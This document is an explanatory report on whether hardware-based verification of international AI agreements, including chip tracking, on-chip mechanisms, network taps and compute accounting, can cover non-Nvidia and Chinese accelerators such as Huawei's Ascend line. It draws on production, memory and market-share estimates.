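# Can hardware verification of AI agreements cover Chinese, custom and novel AI chips?

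## What is hardware verification of AI agreements, and what does it assume about chips?

Hardware verification of AI agreements means checking whether a state or company is keeping its promises about artificial intelligence by examining the computers that the AI runs on. Such a promise might cap the size of a training run (the long computation that produces a model), require safety tests before wide deployment, or halt a line of development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Four of them would forbid training runs above a set threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations across the proposals.

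The operator runs the chips, and the verifier checks whether the operator is complying with the agreement. An operator may be a single company answering to its own government. Verification is harder when the operator is a government that has the cooperation of its domestic companies and wants to cheat undetected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a bilateral deal.

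### How an accelerator is made and used

The relevant chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which work with their memory and board to do AI calculations quickly. Designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, whose line is called Ascend, design the circuits. Some AI and cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, design accelerators for their own work, which are called custom chips or ASICs. Most designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, which prints many copies of a design on a silicon wafer. Each piece cut from the wafer is called a die, and one accelerator may combine several dies.

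The die needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die. Memory is now the most expensive component. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that it rose from 52% to 63% of component spending on accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon between early 2024 and late 2025. Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory into one device. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they lie side by side on a thin silicon layer with short, dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit the connections closely enough together. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 these four companies took over nine-tenths of all CoWoS packaging and, measured by value, of all HBM, whereas their share of advanced logic dies was only around 12%. AI chips are therefore easier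 to count at the packaging line and the memory plant than at the wafer stage, where most of the output goes to other customers.

A finished accelerator goes into a server, next to an ordinary processor (the host CPU) that sends it work. A set of very fast links, called a scale-up fabric, lets many accelerators work as one machine. Slower networks join these groups into a cluster and connect it to storage and users. Large models need many connected accelerators because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not fit into one accelerator's memory. Each chip holds part of the model and keeps exchanging results with the others.

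Analysts often express the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same nominal capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. US export controls instead use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

### Why verifiers look at chips

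Later proposals still build on the design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit observed that harmful and harmless training look alike from outside because they use the same machines and differ at most in code and data. Once a model exists, anyone who holds the weights can copy them undetectably. But making a frontier model took hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and such chips are expensive, hot and hard to hide. Shavit compared them to the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors, which can also enrich it for bombs if they run longer and in a different configuration. International inspectors have dealt with that ambiguity since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970.

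Other resources are worse targets for verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up too little space.

Shavit's scheme operates in three places. On the chip, firmware (the chip's built-in software) pauses work at random moments, copies the part of memory that holds the weights, and stores a hash, a short fingerprint unique to that copy. At the data centre, the operator keeps a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. The verifier re-runs selected segments of the transcript on a cluster both sides trust and checks that the resulting weights match the recorded ones within a small tolerance. At the factory, a consortium of governments records every chip and its owner, so that inspectors can check a random sample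 for missing logs or signs of tampering.

The size of that sample follows from a short calculation. Suppose a forbidden run takes *H* operations, one chip performs *a* operations a day, and the run lasts *T* days. The run then occupies at least *H*/(*aT*) of the operator's *C* chips. If each chip saves *f* snapshots a day at random times, and inspectors also work in periods of *T* days, a chip picked at random carries an incriminating snapshot with probability

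*q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*)).

Inspectors must examine at least log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) chips in each period to catch the run with probability *p*. Shavit calculates an example for a run of about 10²⁵ operations on H100s, with one snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of detection within thirty days. An operator with 100,000 chips would have to submit about 770 a year. A world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232,000 inspections a year. That would take roughly 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

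The verifier has to get two of the quantities, *C* and *a*, from a source other than the chip's own log. If the operator owns more chips than the verifier believes, or faster ones, the sample is too small. Shavit also conceded that checks on training transcripts were heuristic and that researchers had already fooled some of them. Many chips then in use, he acknowledged, lacked the security features the scheme required. Shavit's examples of typical accelerators came from Google, Nvidia and AMD, and included no Chinese designs.

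### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues argue in a working paper from the US research institute RAND that a verifier must confirm both that an operator's declared computing complies with the rules and that the operator does no undeclared large-scale computing. Operators declare computing by reporting it themselves, preferably through technology that keeps the models and data secret. Large-scale means thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

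Declared and undeclared work each give an operator two ways to cheat. A declaration may be false, so the verifier checks that the model was trained or used as described. It may also be accurate but describe a breach, so the verifier checks the declared models, data and code against the rules. Undeclared work may run on chips the verifier knows about, during hours missing from the operator's account, or on chips at a site the verifier doesn't know about. A rational cheat will choose whichever of the four is least likely to be discovered, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

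Hidden sites have had less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals concentrate on controlling chips already under supervision, and they expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a monitor for a cluster's network traffic, adopts the RAND division and places undeclared computing resources outside its scope. So does Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In an exchange headed *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the system still needs chip tracking that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed and said the solutions were more political than technical. This matters for any country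 that can make its own accelerators, because even a perfect monitor on a declared cluster gives no information about an undeclared one.

### The methods

Tracking starts at the factory, where inspectors record each accelerator and give it an identity. They then follow it through packaging, sale and installation until it is destroyed, with spot checks along the way. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training let many small sites act as one large one. Chips sold before the agreement have to be located separately.

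On-chip mechanisms are verification functions built into the accelerator itself. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. In a process called attestation, the chip uses a secret key to sign statements about its identity, software or state. These signed statements could certify which code and data produced a given model. No other method observes the computation as directly, but the verifier has to rely on the chip it is checking. A designer or foundry that the verifier distrusts might plant a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the chip's design or manufacture. Even an accidental flaw in the silicon may be impossible to repair after production, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

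Off-chip devices avoid that dependence because they leave the accelerator unchanged. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable, and other sensors record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals. In Cankaya's system, the taps send the verifier only hashes. The operator keeps the underlying data and must later produce whichever pieces the verifier picks at random, inside a sealed environment on the operator's premises. Engineers can keep such monitors simple and add them to chips already in service. However, the monitoring is imprecise because the verifier has to infer from outside what the chips were doing.

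Re-execution and compute accounting complement each other. In re-execution, the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. This can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. Compute accounting checks for undeclared work by comparing the declared work with how much the chips could have done in that time. If the declared jobs ran slower than they should have, or the chips used more power than those jobs needed, the chips may also have been running something else.

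People can also provide evidence, and this works the same way for any chip. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each applicable to both declared and hidden computing. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. However, a state can still confine a violation to a small, vetted group, and automating AI research will reduce the number of people who need to know about it.

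### How much of this exists

Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies they propose "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed need years of research before they can be used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty mechanisms and found that the most ready were familiar ones such as site inspections, export controls and cloud providers' records. Metering inside the chip, cryptographic proof of training and hardware off-switches are the mechanisms a treaty would need most, but they were among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough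 chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, is more hopeful. It concludes that it appears possible to verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. The two positions are compatible if an agreement is modest or the parties accept intrusive inspections, which Scher and Thiergart also regard as a substitute for missing technology. The engineering firm Amodo is assembling a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot runs on a rack of Nvidia H200s, so its success would not show how well the method works on other accelerators.

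### Five assumptions about chips

The first assumption is that few companies can make accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten base their case for tracking on this. They note that TSMC dominates advanced packaging and fabricates almost all advanced logic, three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. With so few plants, inspectors could watch them all, or governments could shut them. Ansari warns that production may become less concentrated before the other mechanisms are developed.

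On-chip verification also assumes that the accelerator contains security features the verifier can trust. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced some version of these features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones would withstand a determined state. For chips that lack them, Shavit suggested permanently tying the accelerator to a host CPU that has them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether off-chip methods can cover every chip without these features.

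Network taps need chips to be connected by cables that an engineer can reach and that carry data in a format the verifier can interpret. Scale-up fabrics, the fast links between accelerators in a group, often meet neither condition. Baker and colleagues note that the hardware for these links is proprietary or shares a package with the accelerator, so tapping all of it would require a redesign. Cankaya proposes treating a whole group of accelerators as one unit and tapping only the ordinary network link that leads in and out. This works for serving a finished model to users, but training spreads over more machines and would need either a much larger unit or taps on the fast links.

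Re-execution assumes that chips do digital arithmetic that a second machine can reproduce. Shavit observed that two repetitions of the same training run gradually diverge even on identical hardware, so the comparison allows a tolerance. Verification is harder with a different kind of chip, and too large a tolerance makes cheating easier. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that obtained bit-for-bit identical results from language models on different processors, but those processors were all Nvidia GPUs.

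Finally, compute accounting depends on known performance specifications, because the verifier has to know what a chip can do at full speed to judge whether the declared work fills its time. If an operator declares a new accelerator at 80% of its true speed, a fifth of its capacity goes uncounted. With a cluster of 100,000 such chips, the operator could use the equivalent of 20,000 chips for undeclared work, even at a site that inspectors visit.

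## How much AI computing already lies outside Nvidia designs and TSMC factories?

About a third of new AI computing comes from accelerators that Nvidia did not design, but hardly any comes from chips made outside TSMC's factories. Design and manufacture affect different parts of a verification scheme. An accelerator's design determines its security features, its links to neighbouring chips and its speed, so it matters for on-chip mechanisms, network taps and compute accounting. Where the chips are made determines where inspectors would have to go to count them.

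| Accelerator | Designer | Foundry | Outside Nvidia's designs? | Outside TSMC's factories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, B300 | Nvidia | TSMC | No | No |
| TPU | Google, with Broadcom | TSMC | Yes | No |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | SMIC | Yes | Yes |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | SMIC | Yes | Yes |

According to Epoch AI, Google sets the architecture of its TPU, and the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Inspectors at TSMC could therefore count TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs, but they would miss the chips that SMIC now makes for Huawei and for Cambricon, a Beijing designer. Huawei's reliance on SMIC is recent. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found dies made by TSMC, according to Epoch AI.

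### World computing by designer and owner

Epoch AI's public dataset *AI Chip Sales* estimates accelerator deliveries from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. It converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip model's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. For most of the estimates, the upper bound of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the lower bound.

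Counting chips can give a very different result from measuring computing power. In the first quarter of 2024, Google received about 416,000 of its TPU v5e chips and Nvidia shipped about 551,000 H100s and H200s, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Google's chips were three-quarters as numerous as Nvidia's, but each was a fifth as fast as an H100, so together they provided 15% as much computing power.

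Voronoi's graphic *Ranked* compares the computing power shipped by five chip designers in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5% of the total, followed by Google with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. Designs other than Nvidia's supplied the remaining 34.5%. Huawei, the only one of the five with a large alternative to TSMC, supplied just under 3% of the total, and some of its chips still contained TSMC dies.

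Custom chips have since grown quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing capacity to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65% in three months while their capacity doubled, growing faster because Google had moved to more powerful TPUs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes ownership of over 70% of the world's AI computing to five US companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google, the largest owner, held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs, which are not an Nvidia design, made up almost 4 million of that.

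Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI computing, according to an estimate that counts chips Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sold to customers in mainland China but omits smuggled chips. Epoch AI later drew on customs records to estimate where chips are located, rather than who owns them. It estimates that about 10% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself.

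Neither figure includes the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, puts the total at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The countries that host those data centres could admit inspectors without China's consent.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish. In its 2026 study of the company, Epoch AI therefore estimated how much memory Huawei could obtain from each source and how many chips of each type it would equip. The median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend units: 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei expected to ship the same total.

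The conversion to H100-equivalents is simple to reproduce. Both versions of the 950 perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so each counts as roughly 0.505 of an H100. The 910C does not support the 8-bit format used in this comparison, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. With a 16-bit speed of 780 trillion operations a second, against the H100's 989 trillion, a 910C counts as about 0.79. Huawei's output is then

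1,070,000 × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.79 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Dividing 880,000 by 23 million gives 3.8%, which the study reports as "less than 4%". The figure reaches only 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

However, Huawei makes 25% as many chips as Nvidia. The two percentages differ because Nvidia's average chip in 2026 has 6.6 times the computing power of Huawei's (3.9 H100 equivalents versus 0.59).

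The 3.8% figure compares Huawei with Nvidia alone. Huawei's share of world output must be smaller, since Google, Amazon and AMD also make accelerators. If Nvidia still supplies about two-thirds of new computing, as it did in late 2025, Huawei supplies about 2.5% of it. Google received more than twice as much computing from Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 as Huawei will produce all year.

Unit counts also exaggerate Huawei's growth. Its production rises from about 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but its computing output rises by only two-thirds, from 530,000 H100-equivalents to 880,000. Under a treaty that capped the number of accelerators, this would count as nearly a doubling. The 950 is slower than the 910C when measured in H100-equivalents. Huawei reduced each of the 950's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because large dies from SMIC contain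 too many defects.

H100-equivalents don't measure memory, networking or software. Huawei's software is less mature, so its real performance is probably lower than its H100-equivalent figures suggest. However, its 950DT chip does half as much arithmetic as an H100 but moves data to and from memory about as fast, and memory speed often limits how fast a model writes an answer. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its 2026 output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's by arithmetic and 1.4% by memory bandwidth. Huawei's share is therefore larger for serving models to users than for training them.

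Outside estimates of the number of chips also disagree. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Even if the fourfold gap comes only from different definitions, it is a serious problem for a verifier setting the size of an inspection sample.

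### The market inside China

Chinese suppliers have a much larger share at home. The Taipei research firm TrendForce forecasts that domestic chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will have 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025 (reported in Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). It expects chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to have another 23%, and the foreign share to fall from 34% to 21%. These are market shares, so they cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's shares of computing capacity.

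US export controls caused much of this change. Nvidia had designed slower chips for China to comply with the rules, but Washington banned two of them, the A800 and H800, in October 2023 and a third, the H20, in April 2025. The H20 was already a weak competitor, rated at 0.15 of an H100 in Epoch AI's data, less than a fifth of an Ascend 910C. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing in China, at least by rated speed, after official H20 sales stopped.

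US policy could also slow the shift. Nvidia was then preparing to export the H200, which does as much arithmetic as an H100, or nearly seven H20s. A few hundred thousand H200s would noticeably raise the foreign share of computing in China. But Beijing wants to depend less on foreign suppliers whatever Washington permits, and TrendForce's Frank Kung expects Beijing's policy to keep expanding the market for internet companies' own chips.

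Supply limits Huawei more than demand does. The company recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing scarce components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Other Chinese designers are also growing. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its Siyuan 590 accelerators in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024, and is targeting 500,000 chips for 2026. At 0.26 of an H100 each, the 2025 sales equaled only about 29,000 H100s. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are increasing production too, so verification that only Huawei accepted would miss a growing part of China's computing.

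### Training and serving

For an agreement that restricts only training, the market shares above matter less than which chips Chinese developers train on. Li (2026) distinguishes between market share and training use in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. The Straits Times likewise reports that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but intends to use them to run its models.

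DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. But Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend, so large training runs are possible on the hardware.

For most other Chinese models, there is too little public information to establish which chips the developers used. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, searched the documentation of its 4,000 most-downloaded models for the hardware used in training and found that it was sparsely disclosed (*AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*). A developer's announcement that a model runs on Ascend chips is not evidence that the developer trained it on them.

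The main obstacle to training on Ascend appears to be software, which can improve without any new factory. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming system, is years behind, but the Ascend 950 adds hardware support for the style of programming that CUDA uses. Epoch AI describes how improvement might speed up as developers who cannot buy enough Nvidia chips push Ascend to its limits, find faults and help Huawei fix them.

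Huawei is already installing servers at its campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which company documents describe as mainly for training and running large models. The campus is one of China's largest AI data centres, but *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

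### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. That is barely more than Huawei's total for 2026, because its 2026 production depends on foreign parts that are running out. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could buy in China, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

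The range is wider for 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably have grown further by 2030. The absolute number may matter more for an agreement, because Huawei would be producing at least half as much computing in one year as Nvidia did in 2026.

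Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, and it originally promised to double performance with each generation. In September 2026, at its annual conference, Huawei Connect, it presented a faster schedule that targets a sevenfold improvement over two generations, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). SMIC cannot shrink transistors quickly enough to achieve this, so Huawei will use larger packages and redesign the chip to do more calculations at low precision. Improvements confined to 4-bit arithmetic would not appear in H100-equivalents, which count 8-bit operations. Even with the new schedule, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output.

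In the longer term, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, which stacks layers of computing circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei is introducing it in phone chips in 2026 and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. By 2031, Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a process far more advanced than any SMIC has. Nvidia is likely to stack its own, denser dies from 2028.

Phone chips are much easier to stack than accelerators because they are smaller. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone die and assumes that 70% of such dies have no fatal defect. At the same defect density, about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work (0.7^(800/137)). A stack needs two good dies, so if Huawei paired dies without testing them first, about half of the phone stacks would work but only 1% to 2% of the large ones. Bonding failures would reduce both figures further.

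Some analysts think Huawei's main strength is its large systems, which comparisons of single chips don't capture. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley argues that "the effective gap is narrowing" because Huawei is improving its packaging, optical networks and software together. Huawei plans to join 8,192 Ascend chips in one scale-up fabric by the end of 2026, whereas Nvidia's current racks join 72. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best in large systems, but points out that distant chips in such a system share slower, possibly congested links. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

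The disagreement is mostly about how much useful work the chips will do. Better networks and software can bring accelerators closer to their peak speed but cannot raise the peak. Chan's argument is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of total capacity, although if it is right, each Ascend chip would be more useful for training than its specifications suggest.

### What a 4% share means for an agreement

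Measured against the world total, the gap in coverage is small. A regime that tracked only chips from TSMC would have covered about 97% of the computing that the five main designers shipped in late 2025. But a small share of world output is enough for a very large training run. Suppose a developer uses its chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 30% of their rated 8-bit speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then require

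10²⁶ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 22,000 H100-equivalents.

At 30% utilization, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 2.5% of Huawei's 2026 output, and a run of 10²⁷ operations, the highest of the proposed thresholds, would need only a quarter. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascend chips suggests that 30% may be too high for them today. At 3% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations would still need no more than a quarter of the year's output.

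China and the United States are the two countries an effective agreement would most need to include, and foreign suppliers now have only about a fifth of China's AI server market. If verification worked only on Nvidia chips, or only on chips made by TSMC, it would cover most American computing but a shrinking share of China's, and the United States would have little reason to accept those terms.

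For now, Chinese companies also depend on foreign data centres, where they are renting about as much computing in 2026 as Huawei will make that year. Inspectors could check those data centres with the methods designed for Nvidia chips. But if an agreement covered only those data centres, a Chinese developer that wanted to avoid inspection would have a reason to move its training to Huawei's Ascend chips.

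## Can China's domestic chip output be counted, and hidden stocks found?

Inspectors could probably count the accelerators that China makes from now on, if Beijing let them into its chip, memory and packaging plants. Without that access, outsiders' estimates of Huawei's output differ by hundreds of thousands of chips a year. Chips and parts that China acquired earlier are harder to account for, and a satellite search would find only the larger data centres that might hold them.

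### Tracking a chip from wafer to data centre

Factory tracking works like an auditor's stock check. Inspectors record what enters and leaves each stage of production, and the figures have to balance.

1. At the foundry, inspectors count the wafers that carry an accelerator design.
2. The foundry tests every die. Inspectors record how many work and watch the destruction of the rest.
3. At the memory plant, inspectors count the finished HBM stacks and record who receives them.
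4. The packaging plant produces the first working accelerators, so inspectors give each one an identity here.
5. The server maker mounts the accelerators on boards, and inspectors record which server holds which accelerator.
6. At the data centre, inspectors confirm that the servers have arrived and return later for spot checks.

Counting wafers alone would be too imprecise, because the number of accelerators also depends on the yield, the share of pieces that work. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a Washington think tank's report from early 2025, one wafer holds about 80 of the dies that Huawei used in its Ascend 910 chips. A source told CSIS that 20% of them worked fully. The Ascend 910C needs two dies, and about 75% of the chips survived packaging, so one wafer produced

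80 × 0.20 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 6 accelerators.

The Financial Times had reported a yield of about 40%, which would double the result to 12. CSIS's sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggests it may have included dies that only partly worked. An inspector who counted wafers perfectly could therefore still be wrong by a factor of two about the number of accelerators. Counting tested dies instead of wafers removes this uncertainty.

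Inspectors can also check the chip count against memory deliveries. Each 910C contains eight HBM stacks, so 800,000 chips need 6.4 million stacks. If a packaging company had received 8 million, it would have to show inspectors the other 1.6 million, either in storage or in failed packages.

Koopmanschap and Barten add two rules. Members of the agreement would normally refuse to transfer chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside it, and any plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They consider these rules sufficient as long as production depends on TSMC's packaging, the three HBM makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. But Huawei can now make an Ascend 950 without any of these.

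### China's own supply chain

SMIC makes the processor dies. Export controls have kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC prints its most advanced chips with an older generation of ASML machines, which need several passes to draw the finest patterns. In early 2025, CSIS knew of only one plant in China with a working 7-nanometre line, SMIC's SN2 in Shanghai. It was processing about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, and SMIC hoped to reach 50,000 by the end of the year. CSIS could not establish whether SN2 would process all 50,000 or an older plant would process some of them.

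Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC's capacity for such chips would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. But SMIC uses the same lines for phone processors and other designers' chips, so its capacity is only an upper limit on the number of accelerators it could make. Huawei is also equipping its own factories, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that these could produce more than SMIC in 2026. If they do, inspectors at SMIC alone would miss much of China's output.

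Equipment sales are an imperfect guide to where chips are made. According to CSIS's sources, two other Chinese chipmakers bought American tools, assured the sellers that they would make only older kinds of chips, and denied any link with Huawei. Later, the tools that SMIC needed went to SN2.

Huawei's main domestic memory supplier is CXMT, based in Hefei. CXMT has had to publish its revenue, owners and investment plans because it is selling shares to the public. But Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) point out in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that its prospectus does not mention HBM. They estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026. They also estimate that 35% of the memory dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, an overall yield of about 25%. Inspectors could measure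 all these figures, but outsiders have to infer them from accounts in which ordinary memory brings in about 99% of the revenue.

Even less is known about XMC, a smaller HBM maker. Epoch AI assumes that it produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

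China has no single packaging bottleneck comparable to TSMC. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI considers packaging one of China's strengths. JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to stack memory dies for CXMT, so inspectors might have to follow an HBM stack through two companies before it reaches an accelerator.

Chinese equipment makers matter mainly for finding future factories. Huawei set up SiCarrier to copy foreign tools, and another toolmaker, Naura, unveiled a machine for bonding dies together in March 2026. As Chinese factories buy more of their equipment at home, foreign companies' sales records will contain less information about those factories.

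### The Ascend 950PR's memory

Counting HBM would probably miss many of Huawei's chips, even though memory limits the company's output. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei could not make even a million accelerators that year without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI later estimated the number with Chinese HBM at 240,000, which is close to their forecast. But it estimated Huawei's total output at 1.5 million, and half of those chips probably contain no HBM.

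| Chip | Probable memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from an old stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

A regime that tracked only HBM would miss every 950PR, which made up 43% of Huawei's computing output for the year. Inspectors stationed only at China's HBM plants would account for just 240,000 chips and 14% of that output, because the rest of the HBM came from abroad.

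Epoch AI thinks the 950PR contains something similar to LPDDR, a memory common in phones that is cheaper and slower than HBM, but its evidence is indirect. The chip has as much memory as the 910C, 128 gigabytes, but only half the bandwidth. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Huawei was also mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

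Huawei, however, announced two kinds of HBM of its own, developed with CXMT, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI says the 950PR's memory could be a custom or hybrid design, and Downing notes that Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it ships. Inspectors could settle the question by opening a few chips.

The 950PR's slower memory makes it less useful for some work, but it can do as much arithmetic as the 950DT. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. Huawei's published plans include no further accelerators of this kind, although Epoch AI expects that a severe HBM shortage could change those plans.

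Tracking LPDDR as well would be impractical because so much of it goes into phones and other devices, and the supply is growing. CXMT announced mass production of a new generation of memory in September 2026, including two LPDDR chips with higher capacity, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). Packaging plants are a better place to count accelerators, because an inspector there can recognise them by their processor dies, whatever memory they use.

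### Chips and parts from before an agreement

Inspectors would also have to work out how many chips China had made or bought before they arrived. Estimates differ, for example, on how many dies TSMC made for Huawei's intermediaries in breach of US export controls. Government officials told CSIS that there were more than 2 million. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million, and the analyst Lennart Heim estimates about 3 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. The officials' figure is a minimum, so all three may be correct. But the difference between 2 million and 3 million dies is enough to make about 375,000 Ascend 910Cs after packaging losses, equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s.

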